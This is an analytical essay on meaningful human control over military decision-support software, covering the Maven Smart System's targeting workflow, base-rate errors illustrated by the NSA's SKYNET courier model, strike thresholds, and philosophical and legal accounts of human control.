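# Meaningful Human Control over Military Predictions and Computed Options

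## How armed forces compute targets, forecasts and plans

Armed forces use software to find things to attack, to estimate where an enemy will strike and to draft plans. Such software, which engineers call a decision support system, sorts information, makes predictions or proposes options for the person who decides. In most of these uses a person still takes the formal decision. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) dates the first such systems to the 1970s, when programmers built them as intricate decision trees and gradually added expert knowledge.

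An autonomous weapon system, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. An advisory system leaves the last step to a person. *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions*, Arthur Holland Michel's study of computation in military decisions for the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), points out that the computation before that step may be identical. Software that recognizes targets for an officer can later guide a weapon, so the known faults of advisory systems will probably appear in autonomous ones.

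Wood and colleagues want writers to avoid the word "AI" in such debates wherever they can, because an objection to one system often doesn't apply to another. Two of their examples, Clearview AI and Palantir's MetaConstellation, go wrong in different ways. Clearview AI, a company that offered its services to Ukraine, matches faces against billions of images from the internet and typically errs by mistaking one person for another. MetaConstellation combines satellite, radar, ship-tracking and social media data, so its errors may begin in any of those sources. The word "prediction" needs the same care because military writers use it for different kinds of output.

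### Classifications, forecasts and courses of action

A classification labels something that exists now, for example by identifying a building as a command post. The label usually comes with a score, and the system treats it as a positive finding if the score is above a threshold that somebody has set. The label is either right or wrong, and a person with a better view of the building could find out which.

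A forecast concerns something that has not happened yet, such as an attack in a particular district this week. Kevin Baker's essay *Kill Chain* (2026) describes an early case from the Vietnam War, in which American forces scattered twenty thousand acoustic and seismic sensors along the Ho Chi Minh Trail. Computers in Thailand used the signals to predict where supply convoys would be, and aircraft flew to those coordinates. Nobody can verify a forecast by observing the present more closely, and acting on it can make it impossible to tell later whether it was right. If troops move into the district and no attack comes, the forecast may have been wrong, or the troops may have deterred the attackers.

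A course of action is a candidate plan for reaching a military goal, which a commander may choose, change or reject. It can be better or worse by a measure that a person picked, such as speed or fuel use, but it can't be true or false. Tools that draft and compare courses of action appeal to planners because they can save time. In one experiment that Holland Michel cites, such a tool cut a planning process from sixteen hours to twenty minutes.

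A single line on a screen can combine all of these. The ICRC gives the example of a system that reports, with 85 percent confidence, an enemy battle tank that poses a threat, and recommends long-range artillery. The 85 percent clearly applies to the label "tank", but it is unclear whether it also applies to the threat, and it is not evidence that using artillery is better than waiting.

Older systems apply rules that a programmer wrote. A tool that calculates an aircraft's range from its fuel and speed always gives the same answer for the same inputs, and an officer can check the calculation. A machine-learning system derives its own rules from examples. Given many images that people have labeled "missile", it scores new objects by how closely they resemble those images. Holland Michel notes that machine learning copes better with tasks that nobody can reduce to written rules, but users may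 be unable to tell why the system gave a particular answer. An enemy that changes its habits or disguises its vehicles can also make the examples obsolete.

### Project Maven

The best documented of these systems is the Maven Smart System, which the US military uses to combine intelligence feeds, review targets and assign weapons. It grew out of Project Maven, which Robert Work, then US Deputy Secretary of Defense, founded by memo in April 2017. Drones were filming far more video than analysts could watch, so the project's first task was to apply computer vision, software that finds objects in images, to the footage. Google supplied technology until 2018, when more than four thousand employees signed a letter of protest and the company declined to renew its contract. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who ran the project, had hoped that Google would build a digital map of the battlefield on which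 an officer could click a dot and get its coordinates for a strike. *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026) describes how he then pitched the idea to Palantir, a data-analysis company. That pitch led to the Maven Smart System.

The Army's XVIII Airborne Corps developed the Maven system in a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco 2024) reports that a cell of roughly 20 people using Maven matched the performance of the 2003 Iraq war's targeting cell, which had more than two thousand. This comparison has become the standard argument for the system. However, it compares an exercise with a war, and it measures efficiency without giving an error rate for either cell.

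Maven has since spread quickly. NATO bought a version in March 2025, according to the defense publisher Janes. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, estimated that it had roughly 80,000 users in *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* (2026), but the estimate is extrapolated from Palantir's own claim that the number doubles every six months. In March 2026 the Pentagon ordered that Maven become a permanent budget program. By October the Marine Corps had opened it to all its commands, including the reserves, according to Terrill's *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (2026). American forces have also used it in war, most heavily against Iran.

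### One target, from sensor to approval

Outsiders know the system mainly from demonstrations, officials' talks and interviews, so the classified version may well differ in places. But the outline is clear enough to follow a single object through it, such as a truck that stands beside a warehouse and might be a missile launcher.

The system works from data about the truck. In 2024 the American command for the Middle East drew on 179 sources of data, including drone video, radar and intercepted signals. Maven shows this data as layers on one map, and operators can switch each layer on or off. Before Maven, Cukor roughly estimates, analysts spent 97 percent of their time collecting such material and 3 percent analyzing it. Operators still cannot see what no sensor recorded, however, and much of the information about buildings comes from older records. Baker reports that one entry in the Defense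 Intelligence Agency's database of facilities was not updated for more than a decade.

Next, computer-vision models search the imagery and compute a label and a score for the truck. If it resembles the launchers in a model's training images closely enough, a yellow box appears around it on the analyst's screen. The analyst can study the picture and confirm or reject the label. An object that scores below the threshold gets no box, so the analyst will find it only by searching the unmarked parts of the picture. Users can notice when a model performs badly, but they cannot always fix it themselves. Soldiers told Probasco's team that changing weather had degraded one algorithm, and they needed its developers to improve it.

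Three clicks then turn the boxed truck into a target nomination, a proposal to consider a person, place or object for attack. The software computes little at this point. It opens a record on a board whose columns stand for stages of the process, and the record moves across them from left to right. The board also distinguishes "deliberate" from "dynamic" targets, which affects every later step. Planners prepare deliberate targets in advance, and *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) puts the standard planning cycle for air strikes at 72 hours. Dynamic targets, such as a moving launcher, turn up unexpectedly and may leave reviewers only minutes.

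Reviewers have to establish what the truck is, exactly where it is, whether the law permits an attack on it and how it ranks against other targets. What they see depends on their role. Palantir's *Target Workbench* (2023), a sheet for one of its targeting products, gives the example of an imagery analyst who sees only the columns "In Investigation" and "Sent for Approval". Probasco describes similar restrictions by role and clearance in Maven. These restrictions protect secrets, but an analyst with doubts may see different information from the officer who approves the strike.

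Since late 2024, reviewers have also had language models, the technology behind chatbots, but accounts disagree about what these models do in Maven. Baker says they only summarize documents and answer questions, and do not detect targets or match weapons to them. Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, writes that commanders can use them to generate lists of targets and rank these by strategic importance. CSIS, which had access to unpublished Palantir documents, gives an intermediate account in which language models look for patterns across thousands of detections and help analysts develop courses of action. The accounts are compatible if computer vision detects objects such as trucks and a language model helps decide which of them matter. In that case Baker understates the model's influence, because the order of a list affects which targets a hurried officer examines at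 all.

If the reviewers accept that the truck is a launcher, Maven compares the aircraft and artillery within reach and ranks them as courses of action. Flecto's *Multi-Domain AI* transcribes a demonstration by Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, in which users could adjust the ranking criteria: the fit between munition and target, the time to reach the target, fuel and remaining weapons. The criteria shown did not include expected harm to civilians, although CSIS writes that the same interface displays information about civilian populations. The officer can pick any option on the list but has to think of unlisted ones, such as waiting or watching the truck for another day.

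The last step is approval. Baker writes that the system either sends the package to a superior or moves it to execution, depending on the user's authority. Once a person has approved an artillery strike, Maven sends the guns the target data and the order to fire. In *Palantir streamlining software and personnel role towards automated targeting*, Rozouvan reports that Palantir's representatives described an even shorter path, in which the software sends a message to an aircraft's fire-control computer and the pilot only has to confirm by releasing the missile. After the strike, damage reports go back into the system and inform the next list of targets.

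A person can intervene at each of these points, but Holland Michel worries that software increasingly merges them. In his account, where several people once each made a judgment, one person now receives a finished proposal and must decide whether to rely on the system, which gets harder as the system takes over more steps. He wrote before machine learning had spread widely in such roles, and he drew on interviews and published research rather than measurements. CSIS argues instead that Maven speeds decisions "without sacrificing analytical rigor or judgment quality", but its evidence is about speed and volume. Much depends on whether analysts use the time they once spent collecting data to examine each target longer or to process more targets. Army leaders have said they hope for a thousand decisions on targets in an hour.

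When a human is "in the loop", nothing happens until a person acts. When a human is "on the loop", the system proceeds unless a person stops it, as with air defenses that automatically fire at incoming missiles once operators have switched them to that mode. Officials describe Maven as keeping a human in the loop, a term that specifies when the person acts but not how much the person knows.

This explains the interest in automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking or to miss what the machine did not flag. An analyst shows this bias by confirming the yellow box around a truck full of drainpipes, or by overlooking an unboxed launcher in the next field. According to the ICRC, people are especially prone to automation bias when the output fits what they already expected. Some users make the opposite mistake and distrust a machine that is right.

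### The rules that the person has to apply

The law of armed conflict makes people responsible for following its rules on attacks. Three of these rules are directly relevant to computed advice. Their main written source is the First Additional Protocol of 1977 to the Geneva Conventions.

The principle of distinction requires attackers to direct their attacks only at combatants and military objectives. Civilians are immune from attack except while they take a direct part in the fighting. An object is a military objective if it makes an effective contribution to military action and its destruction offers a definite military advantage in the circumstances of the time. A label such as "launcher" or "command post" is therefore only evidence for a legal finding.

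The rule of proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage. Software can estimate how far a blast will reach and how many people are likely to be within that range. There is no formula for weighing harm to those people against military advantage, and the ICRC holds that a human must make the comparison.

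The rule on precautions requires armed forces to take constant care to spare civilians. They must do everything feasible to verify that a target is a military objective before attacking it, and must call off the attack if the target turns out to be civilian. The rule also covers the choice of weapons and timing. Decision-support software can help because commanders must assess the information available to them, and the software gives them access to more of it. The ICRC accepts that such software can help, but considers that a commander who relies solely on one system's output is unlikely to have met the obligation.

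The protocol requires attackers to presume, in case of doubt, that a person is a civilian and that a place such as a school or a house is not serving a military purpose. It sets no percentage for doubt, so whoever chooses a system's threshold decides, in practice, how much doubt an analyst sees. The United States never ratified the protocol, but in 2023 the Pentagon added a similar presumption to its law of war manual.

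### From autonomous weapons to advice

"Meaningful human control" entered this debate in 2013, when Article 36, a British advocacy organization, used the phrase in its campaign on autonomous weapons. States held a first, informal meeting of experts on such weapons at the United Nations in Geneva in 2014 and began formal talks there in 2017, and the phrase became common in these discussions. It refers to the demand that a person play a substantial part, not merely a formal one, in a decision to use force. Exactly what this requires is disputed, and philosophers and lawyers have developed rival theories.

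Software that only advises fell outside those talks because a human formally decides. Nadibaidze, in *Do AI Decision Support Systems ‘Support’ Humans in Military Decision-Making* (2024), objects that a person's presence doesn't guarantee real involvement or judgment that fits the situation. The ICRC also calls for meaningful human control over advice. It wants users to have the time and ability to understand an output, challenge it, compare it with another source and disregard it. American commanders answer that the condition is already met. "Humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot", Admiral Brad Cooper, who led the campaign against Iran, wrote in March 2026. He may be right, but that doesn't answer the objection, because Nadibaidze and the ICRC are asking what the person who makes the final decision was able to know and change.

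The evidence on that question is scattered and varies widely in kind. Statisticians can calculate how many false alarms a detector of rare targets will raise. Philosophers and lawyers have proposed tests for control, while critics of military prediction dispute its premises. Archives record what commanders did with earlier computed warnings. Psychologists have run experiments on how people use machine advice, usually far from any battlefield, and armed forces have tested it in exercises and simulated wars. Evidence from actual wars includes insiders' testimony, notably about Lavender, a system that the Israeli army used in Gaza, and investigations of particular strikes, such as *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) on Somalia. Governments and suppliers have made written commitments.

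## What statistical theory says about military prediction

The number of false alarms a detector raises depends on how rare its targets are. Suppose an army searches 10,000 sites, 100 of which are military. Its software flags 90 percent of the military sites and wrongly flags 5 percent of the others.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military sites | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Other sites | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
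| All sites | 585 | 9,415 | 10,000 |

Only 90 of the 585 flags are correct, or about 15 percent. The other 495 are false positives, non-military sites that the software flags. The supplier could still truthfully advertise 95 percent accuracy, because the software sorts 9,495 of the 10,000 sites correctly. A program that never flagged anything would be 99 percent accurate.

The cause is the low base rate, the share of all the cases examined that really belong to the class in question. Here it is 1 percent. Bayes' theorem gives the general formula. If b is the base rate, d the share of real targets that the software flags and f the share of everything else that it flags, then:

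share of flags that are right = (d × b) / (d × b + f × (1 − b))

On a test range where half of 10,000 objects are military, the same software would flag 4,500 objects correctly and 250 wrongly, so 95 percent of its flags would be right. To reach 95 percent in the field, it would need a false-positive rate of about one in 2,000 instead of one in 20. An "error rate" is just as hard to interpret when the report doesn't say what it is a percentage of. The 10 percent that insiders reported for Lavender could mean that a tenth of the people it flagged were civilians or that it flagged a tenth of all civilians, which are very different results.

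Checking the flags against a second source helps if that source errs for different reasons. Suppose drone video has the same error rates as the software, but its mistakes are unrelated to the software's. It would confirm 81 of the 90 real sites and about 25 of the 495 false ones, so roughly three-quarters of the sites that passed both checks would be military. If the same farm machinery looks like a launcher in both sources, the second check adds almost nothing.

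### SKYNET

The US National Security Agency (NSA) faced a far lower base rate when it searched Pakistani phone records for al-Qaeda couriers. The public figures on this program, called SKYNET, come from a leaked slide deck of June 2012, which The Intercept published as *SKYNET* (2015). The agency's analysts scanned about 55 million phones that had appeared in Pakistan and nowhere else except Afghanistan. They compared the phones on 80 features of their users' pattern of life, meaning the routine movements and contacts from which an analyst infers identity or intent. They deliberately did not trace calls from known couriers.

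The analysts had only seven couriers' phones to learn from. They trained a model on six, tested whether it could find the seventh among other phones, and repeated this for each of the seven. They used 100,000 randomly drawn phones as innocent comparisons. The best method was a random forest, which combines the votes of many simple decision trees. When they set the threshold so that the model missed half of the couriers, it wrongly flagged 0.18 percent of the random phones. After the analysts added more training examples, the rate fell to 0.008 percent.

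Even these small rates amount to thousands of phones. Popular Science's *Can The NSA's Machines Recognize A Terrorist?* calculated that 0.18 percent of the 55 million phones the NSA scanned is about 99,000. The lower rate gives 4,400. Some press reports put the number at 15,000 because they applied the lower rate to Pakistan's whole population of more than 180 million instead of the scanned phones.

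The share of flags that would have been right depends on the number of couriers, which the slides do not give. If there were 100, the model would have flagged 4,450 phones, of which 50, or about 1 in 89, belonged to couriers. For half of the flags to be right, Pakistan would have needed 8,800 couriers. With 100 couriers, the list would still have been a valuable source of leads, because a phone on it was about six thousand times more likely to be a courier's than a random phone, but almost everyone on it would have been wrongly identified if it had been used as a list of targets.

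The figure of 4,400 is a rough estimate. A false-positive rate of 0.008 percent among 100,000 test phones means that the model flagged eight. Chance could easily have made that number four or fifteen, so the figure for 55 million phones could plausibly lie between about 1,900 and 8,700. A few of the eight may also have belonged to real couriers, since the analysts assumed that randomly chosen phones belonged to innocent people.

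The detection rate is much less certain. Seven cases can't be split in half, so "half missed" must involve rounding or averaging. Finding four couriers out of seven is consistent with a true detection rate anywhere from 18 to 90 percent. The slides also count each pairing of a phone number with a SIM card, so the seven may not have been seven people. If one courier used two phones, the model could have learned his habits from one and then detected him through the other. Jim Treinen, a security researcher interviewed in SC Magazine's *Is an NSA algorithm really killing thousands of innocent people*, warned that such a small training set risks overly optimistic results.

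The analysts added training examples to improve the model, but they took them from intelligence reports containing the word "courier" and kept only phones with "interesting" travel patterns. This selected for the behavior that the model was meant to discover. They were also encouraged that 21 of the 500 highest-scoring phones were already under surveillance, when chance would have produced fewer than one. This shows that high scores correlated with the agency's earlier suspicions, which could have been wrong.

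One slide shows the highest-scoring phone among those that had traveled to Peshawar and Lahore. It probably belonged to Ahmad Zaidan, Al Jazeera's bureau chief in Islamabad, who had interviewed Osama bin Laden. A reporter who visits militants travels much as a courier does, so the model may have matched the travel pattern correctly but picked out a reporter instead of a courier.

None of this shows that the United States attacked anyone because of SKYNET. The NSA's analysts called their results preliminary, and Just Security's *How Should International Law Deal With Doubt in the Era of Drones* says it is more likely that such analysis was one of several sources that people weighed. The 4,400 are phones that the model would have wrongly flagged, not strikes.

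### When to act on a probability

Suppose software gives a trustworthy probability, p, that a building is military. "Trustworthy" means that of all the buildings it scores at 80 percent, about 80 percent are military. Many systems' scores do not have this property, so an officer should not read them as probabilities without a test.

Let C1 be the cost of a wrongful strike and C2 the cost of a missed target. If the officer strikes, the building is civilian with probability 1 − p, so the expected cost is (1 − p) × C1. If the officer holds fire, the expected cost is p × C2. Striking has the lower expected cost when (1 − p) × C1 is less than p × C2, which rearranges to:

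p > C1 / (C1 + C2)

If a wrongful strike is 19 times as bad as a missed target, the threshold is 19/20, or 0.95. If the two are equally bad, it is 0.5. The formula can also be used to infer values from conduct. An army that struck all 585 flagged sites in the opening example would hit 5.5 civilian sites for every military one. Striking them all would minimize expected loss only if missing a target were at least 5.5 times as bad as a wrongful strike.

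The formula assumes that the officer must either fire or let the target go, but looking again is often better than both. If wrongly firing counts as a loss of 19 and wrongly holding fire as a loss of 1, firing at a 99 percent probability still has an expected loss of 0.19. A check that settled the question would therefore be worth making unless the chance of the target escaping in the meantime was about one in five or higher. An officer who treats 0.95 as permission to fire will skip many checks that would reduce the expected loss.

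No data set contains C1 or C2. Whoever sets the threshold decides how many escaped launchers are as bad as one strike on a family's home. This is a moral and legal choice, even if an engineer makes it by accepting a default setting.

The law does not simply permit the trade that the formula describes. If C2 is large enough, the formula favors striking a building that is probably a home. For example, if missing a target is nine times as bad as a wrongful strike, the formula favors striking once the probability that the building is military exceeds 0.1. The presumption of civilian status has no exception for valuable targets. The rule of proportionality lets attackers weigh only the incidental harm from an attack on a military objective, so they can't use it to offset doubt about whether the target is military.

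Lawyers disagree about how much doubt the law tolerates. Just Security cites the ICRC's view that, because many states objected to a strict reading of the presumption, attackers must carefully assess whether there are "sufficient indications to warrant an attack". The American manual listed time, resources and money among the factors that determine whether a precaution is feasible. The law therefore lets attackers weigh such factors to some extent, but no rule sets a probability threshold.

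The probability may also be about the wrong thing. Just Security points out that membership in a suspect network does not by itself make a person a lawful target. Even a perfectly accurate probability that someone is a courier would not establish whether that person is taking a direct part in hostilities. Critics also dispute whether such categories are sound.

### What cheaper prediction leaves to people

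*Artificial Intelligence in War* (Goldfarb and Lindsay, 2020) divides a decision into data, prediction, judgment and action. Prediction means filling in missing information from available data, so it covers labels on present objects as well as forecasts. Judgment means deciding what is valuable. In the case of the building, the images are data, p is a prediction, setting C1 and C2 is part of judgment, and striking or waiting is the action.

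Goldfarb and Lindsay draw their main claim from economics. When bread gets cheaper, people buy more butter, because they eat the two together. Machine learning has made prediction easier, so Goldfarb and Lindsay expect a greater need for the good data and human judgment that go with it. An army that receives a thousand predictions a day would have to judge how far to rely on each one. Even junior soldiers would then need to understand the politics of a situation and assess whether the data behind a prediction are reliable.

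*Prediction, Judgment, and Complexity* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2019) sets out the formal model behind the claim. A decision-maker chooses between a safe action with a known payoff and a risky one that may be better or worse, depending on the state of the world. Somebody has to work out how good the risky action is in each state, which takes time and effort. Until then, even a perfect prediction of the state is useless, because the decision-maker does not know which action is better in that state and chooses the safe one anyway. In the paper's everyday example, a bank that is unsure whether a card payment is fraudulent needs to know how bad it is to refuse an honest customer and how bad it is to pay a thief.

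Agrawal and colleagues find that prediction and judgment increase each other's value as long as judgment is not too difficult. Goldfarb and Lindsay, who make the military argument, emphasize how hard judgment is in war, so the model gives their claim the least support for the hardest decisions. The model also assumes that only people can work out payoffs, which was reasonable in 2019. Language models can now produce a plausible ranking of outcomes on request, so the better reason for leaving judgment to people is that they are answerable for it.

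People don't necessarily exercise more judgment when more is needed. Goldfarb and Lindsay note that where people can specify their judgment in advance, one decision can govern many cases, which encourages armies to concentrate decisions at the top. To set a threshold, for example, someone weighs the two errors once, and the software then applies that threshold to every building until someone changes it.

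Goldfarb and Lindsay expect the division of work between people and machines to differ by task. Logistics has plentiful data and clear goals, so machines can do much of it alone, while strategy has neither. In intelligence and planning, data are plentiful but judgment is hard, so people will have to work hard to guide and audit the software. They think automation is most dangerous where the goal seems clear but the data are poor, as in targeting. An order to destroy launchers is easy to write down, and the software will act on it even when the images are poor.

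### Institutions, induction and the commander

*War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* (Lindsay, 2023) traces good data and clear judgment to institutions, meaning the shared rules and arrangements that let people cooperate. For example, a ride-hailing company can automate its routes and bills because maps follow common standards and the next trip resembles millions of past ones. Its data depend on agreements about formats, access, quality control and maintenance. Its goals stay stable because managers, courts and customers broadly agree on what a completed trip is.

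War undermines these conditions. Lindsay examines eight that the economist Erik Brynjolfsson and the computer scientist Tom Mitchell consider favorable to machine learning, including large sets of examples, clear feedback and a task that changes slowly, and finds that war complicates all of them. Tolerance for error is the closest to being met, because commanders accept that some bombs miss, but it does not hold for a hostage rescue or a nuclear operation. Lindsay also revives an argument by David Parnas, a computer scientist who resigned in the 1980s from an advisory panel on President Reagan's missile defense program. Parnas objected that the program's software had to contain assumptions about enemy weapons, which the enemy could change on the day of battle, and that nobody could test the software realistically beforehand.

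The spread of Maven fits Lindsay's main argument well, though it makes his joke that war at machine speed would always be ten years away look dated. He expects automation to succeed where organizations have made a problem stable, and Maven relies on shared data feeds, access rules and developers who repair its models. Its adoption is much better evidence that officers find it useful than that its output stays accurate against an enemy trying to spoil it.

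Hunter and Bowen (2023) go further in *We'll never have a model of an AI major-general*, arguing that no amount of data or computing power would be enough. Machine learning is inductive: it generalizes from past cases to new ones. Command, in their view, requires abduction, the search for a hypothesis that would explain a puzzling observation, and they hold that one kind of logic can't replace the other. Suppose an enemy column stops short of an undefended bridge. An inductive system might report that most columns that stop have run out of fuel, while a commander might wonder whether this one stopped because the bridge is mined or because its general wants to be seen there.

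Statistical theory partly supports their argument. To calculate a probability for the column, an analyst must first choose a base rate, and it is unclear which one is relevant. It could be the rate for all halted columns, for halts near bridges or for this particular general. Narrowing the comparison to fit the case more closely leaves fewer past examples, and eventually none.

In *Fighting with Data*, a US Army War College monograph, Pfaff (2026) nevertheless argues that AI is especially useful for abduction. He opens with an invented scenario in which a model flags an oddly dispersed group of armored vehicles. Soldiers suspect a feint, or an attempt to protect something valuable nearby, and adjust the model to look for radio signals and supply trucks that would fit either explanation. The soldiers form the hypotheses, but the scenario shows that software can contribute to abductive reasoning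 by flagging anomalies and searching for evidence. Hunter and Bowen's stronger claim also depends on how a system is trained, which does not settle what it can produce. A language model trained on past text can list several explanations for a halted column within seconds, possibly including some that the staff had missed.

Testing such output is a separate difficulty, and on this point Pfaff is closer to the skeptics. A record of many checked labels justifies some trust in a classifier. Recommended plans leave no such record, because the best available plan may fail and one based on a spurious correlation may succeed, so the result doesn't settle a plan's quality.

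### Adapting enemies and distorted data

All these calculations treat d, f and b as fixed, but all three change in war. If the enemy in the opening example moves half of its military sites into ordinary-looking buildings that the software never flags, correct flags fall from 90 to 45. False flags stay at 495, so only 8 percent of flags are correct. Engineers can lower the threshold to recover some of the hidden sites, but this adds false flags.

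Goldfarb and Lindsay expect this kind of response, since an enemy facing a machine that solves one problem well has a strong incentive to change the problem. The enemy can adopt tactics absent from the training data or feed the system false data. Brenner (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Surprise*, adds that intelligence agencies often lack the data they need to avoid surprise, because of gaps in collection, secrecy barriers and deliberate deception. He still expects AI to improve short-term political forecasts.

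Data also go out of date when the enemy does nothing. Roads, uniforms and farming seasons change, and a model trained on how villages normally look in May may flag ordinary harvest activity. Successful strikes also make later flags less reliable. If the army destroys the 90 military sites that its software found, only 10 remain among 9,910 sites. Another search with the same error rates would yield 9 correct flags and 495 false ones, so fewer than 2 percent would be right. Analysts can reduce the number of false flags by keeping a list of sites they have already cleared, but the list also goes out of date.

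Acting on predictions also distorts the data used to train the next model. Analysts investigate flagged sites and mostly ignore the rest, so the 10 military sites that the software missed enter the records as civilian. Engineers then train the next model to classify similar sites as civilian. Analysts would have to inspect a random sample of unflagged sites to find these errors. Only about one in 940 of those sites is military, so few staffs would think the effort worthwhile.

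False positives can do more harm than misses if the army attacks the flagged sites. Suppose it strikes all 585 and, with nobody on the ground to check, records each as a destroyed military site. According to those records, the software was right every time. Engineers who train a new model on them will give it 585 examples of military sites, of which 495 were something else. Armies may record their uncertainty more honestly than this, but the records are often not much more informative. Just Security notes that American officials classed the great majority of people killed in certain drone strikes as "unknown". Forecasts create a milder version of the problem. If the army patrols a district where software predicts attacks, it will record more incidents there than in districts it doesn't visit, and the next forecast will probably lead it to send patrols back.

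### Comparing software with human analysts

Defenders of these systems reply that people err too. Informants lie or misremember, tired analysts misread video, and soldiers who call in air strikes sometimes give the wrong position. According to Just Security, there is no legal reason to treat a program's output as inherently different from an informant's report, since either may be wrong and the question is how much weight people give it. Base rates also apply to people, so an analyst who searched all 10,000 sites with the software's error rates would produce the same 495 false alarms.

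Analysts, however, usually start from a lead, such as a tip or an intercepted call. Suppose they examine 200 sites on which they have leads, and 60 of these are military. With the same error rates as the software, they would flag 54 military sites and 7 others, so 89 percent of their flags would be right. They would also miss the 40 military sites on which they had no leads. Software has the advantage of being able to search everything, but doing so lowers its base rate. SKYNET's designers gave up the information in known couriers' calls to search 55 million phones.

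A fair test would compare analysts alone, software alone and analysts with software on the same cases, with the same sources and the same time. Military sites would be as rare among the cases as they are in the field. The testers would need to establish the truth from evidence that none of the three had supplied, and to inspect some unflagged sites too. They would then compare false alarms at an equal rate of missed targets, because anyone can reduce false alarms by flagging fewer sites. Because enemies adapt, the testers would repeat the test with new data. They should also check whether mistakes cluster, since ten copies of one model will misread the same buildings, while ten analysts will probably misread different ones.

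The comparison would also have to include the number of errors, not just the error rate. If analysts nominate 100 targets a week and 20 percent are wrong, they make 20 wrong nominations a week. If software halves the error rate but lets the same staff nominate 1,000 targets a week, they make 100.

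## What philosophers and lawyers require of human control

A system's error rate does not measure how much control its user has. An officer's screen might show a building that software has labeled a command post, with a score of 0.87, and list three ways to strike it: artillery in 4 minutes, a guided bomb in 12 or a drone's missile in 20. Nothing happens until she clicks on one of them. She formally decides, but the main accounts of meaningful human control differ on what else she needs to have such control.

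### From a slogan to conditions

Article 36's *Killer Robots* (2013) introduced the phrase "meaningful human control" in a critique of British policy. The British government had promised that weapons would always remain under human control. Article 36 replied that the promise was too easy to keep, because somebody always sets some of a weapon's mission parameters. It proposed three requirements for every individual attack. The operator and the planners must have adequate information about the target area, the aims of the mission, the likely effects and the reason why "any specific object has been suggested as a target". The operator must start the attack by a positive action. The people who assess the information and carry out the attack must be accountable for the result.

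The officer's click is a positive action, and a log with her name on it would make her accountable, but she lacks adequate information. A score of 0.87 shows roughly how well the building matches the software's pattern for a command post, but not which features produced the match. In a briefing for members of parliament, Article 36 (2015) added that control must amount to more than pressing a button in response to a computer's prompt. The organization was writing about autonomous weapons, but its demand for a reason behind each suggestion fits advisory software even better, because such software is built to suggest targets.

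Others soon dropped the words "individual attacks". *Considering how Meaningful Human Control might move the discussion forward*, a 2014 paper from the United Nations' disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), warned that people were using the phrase "meaningful human control" without specifying whether a human should control the attack, the critical functions of a weapon or the weapon system as a whole. The officer can stop this attack, but she has no control over how the software picked the building or drew up the list.

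Horowitz and Scharre (2015), in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, started from the way armed forces already use weapons. They concluded that control has these components:

1. Operators make informed, conscious decisions about using the weapon.
2. They know enough about the target, the weapon and the context to ensure that the action is lawful.
3. Designers have built and tested the weapon for effective control, and operators have the training to use it.

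Horowitz and Scharre give the example of a fighter pilot who fires at an aircraft beyond visual range. The pilot has seconds to decide and relies entirely on sensors and computers, but they hold that he is in control. If they are right, the officer doesn't need to see the building herself. However, this kind of control depends heavily on testing and training. A pilot can rely on radar because engineers know how it fails and instructors have taught him the signs. The officer would need similar knowledge about the classifier, including how it performs on buildings in this region.

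Horowitz and Scharre also describe a disagreement about the concept's purpose. Some lawyers treat meaningful human control as a design principle that helps people obey the existing law of war. Others consider it a separate requirement, so that a strike could satisfy every existing rule and still be unacceptable because of how people decided on it. Horowitz and Scharre defined the concept without endorsing it. In a statement to the United Nations a month later, their institute, CNAS (2015), left open whether states should adopt it.

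### Tracking and tracing

Lists of conditions like these don't explain why meeting them would amount to control. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) takes an explanation from the philosophy of free will. According to John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, a person is responsible for an action if the process that led to it responds to reasons and is the person's own. A man whose phobia keeps him indoors when someone outside needs rescuing fails the first condition, because he recognizes a strong reason to act but cannot respond to it. Someone who acts under brainwashing fails the second. The paper applies both conditions to decisions that people and machines produce together.

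They call the first condition tracking. A decision-making system must respond to the human moral reasons that are relevant in the circumstances, however many layers of software separate the person from the effect. To define "respond", they borrow from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge, which considers what would happen if the facts were different. For the officer's building, tracking requires roughly the following:

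1. If the building were a home, the system would not treat it as a command post.
2. If it were a command post, the system would treat it as one, in fog or snow as well as on a clear day.
3. If the reasons against a strike were stronger, for example because a school had reopened next door, the system would behave differently.

A correct label is therefore not enough, because a classifier can reach it from irrelevant features. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe an image classifier that seemed to distinguish wolves from huskies but had learned to detect snow, which appeared in most of the wolf pictures. A classifier that has learned to detect parked cars and antennas may label this command post correctly but would also flag a clinic that has them. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that no system passes such tests every time, so somebody has to decide how much reliability is enough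 for the purpose.

The officer's software fails the third test because it ranks strikes by speed and would show the same list whether or not there was a school. But Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven count the operators and the interface as part of the system. If the officer knows about the school and would refuse to strike because of it, the system as a whole still responds to that reason. Whether it does therefore depends on what she knows and how much time she has to decide.

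Tracking doesn't guarantee good conduct. A commander who knows that a weapon can't tell civilians from soldiers, and uses it anyway to gain an advantage, is in control of an unlawful attack. The definition also leaves open whose reasons count. The relevant reasons may be those of lawmakers or designers, and people who disagree about that will disagree about whether a system is under control.

The second condition, tracing, requires that at least one person involved in designing or using the system can understand both what the system can do and that others may legitimately hold that person responsible for its effects. The usual example is a drunk driver, who can't control the car at the moment of the crash but is responsible because of the earlier choice to drink. Similarly, an officer's responsibility may date from the day her unit accepted the software. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven argue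 that users have a duty to check in advance whether a system will let them do what they ought to do, and that designers must not make this check unduly difficult.

Tracing can fail even when everyone means well. Suppose the engineers know that nobody has tested the classifier on mud-brick houses, but assume that commanders will decide when to trust it. The officer knows that she will answer for the strike, but believes the software works everywhere. Tracing requires at least one person to understand both the software's limits and their own responsibility for its use, and no one here does. Assigning legal responsibility to the officer doesn't solve this. She would have to learn what the engineers know, or they would have to accept responsibility for how she uses their work.

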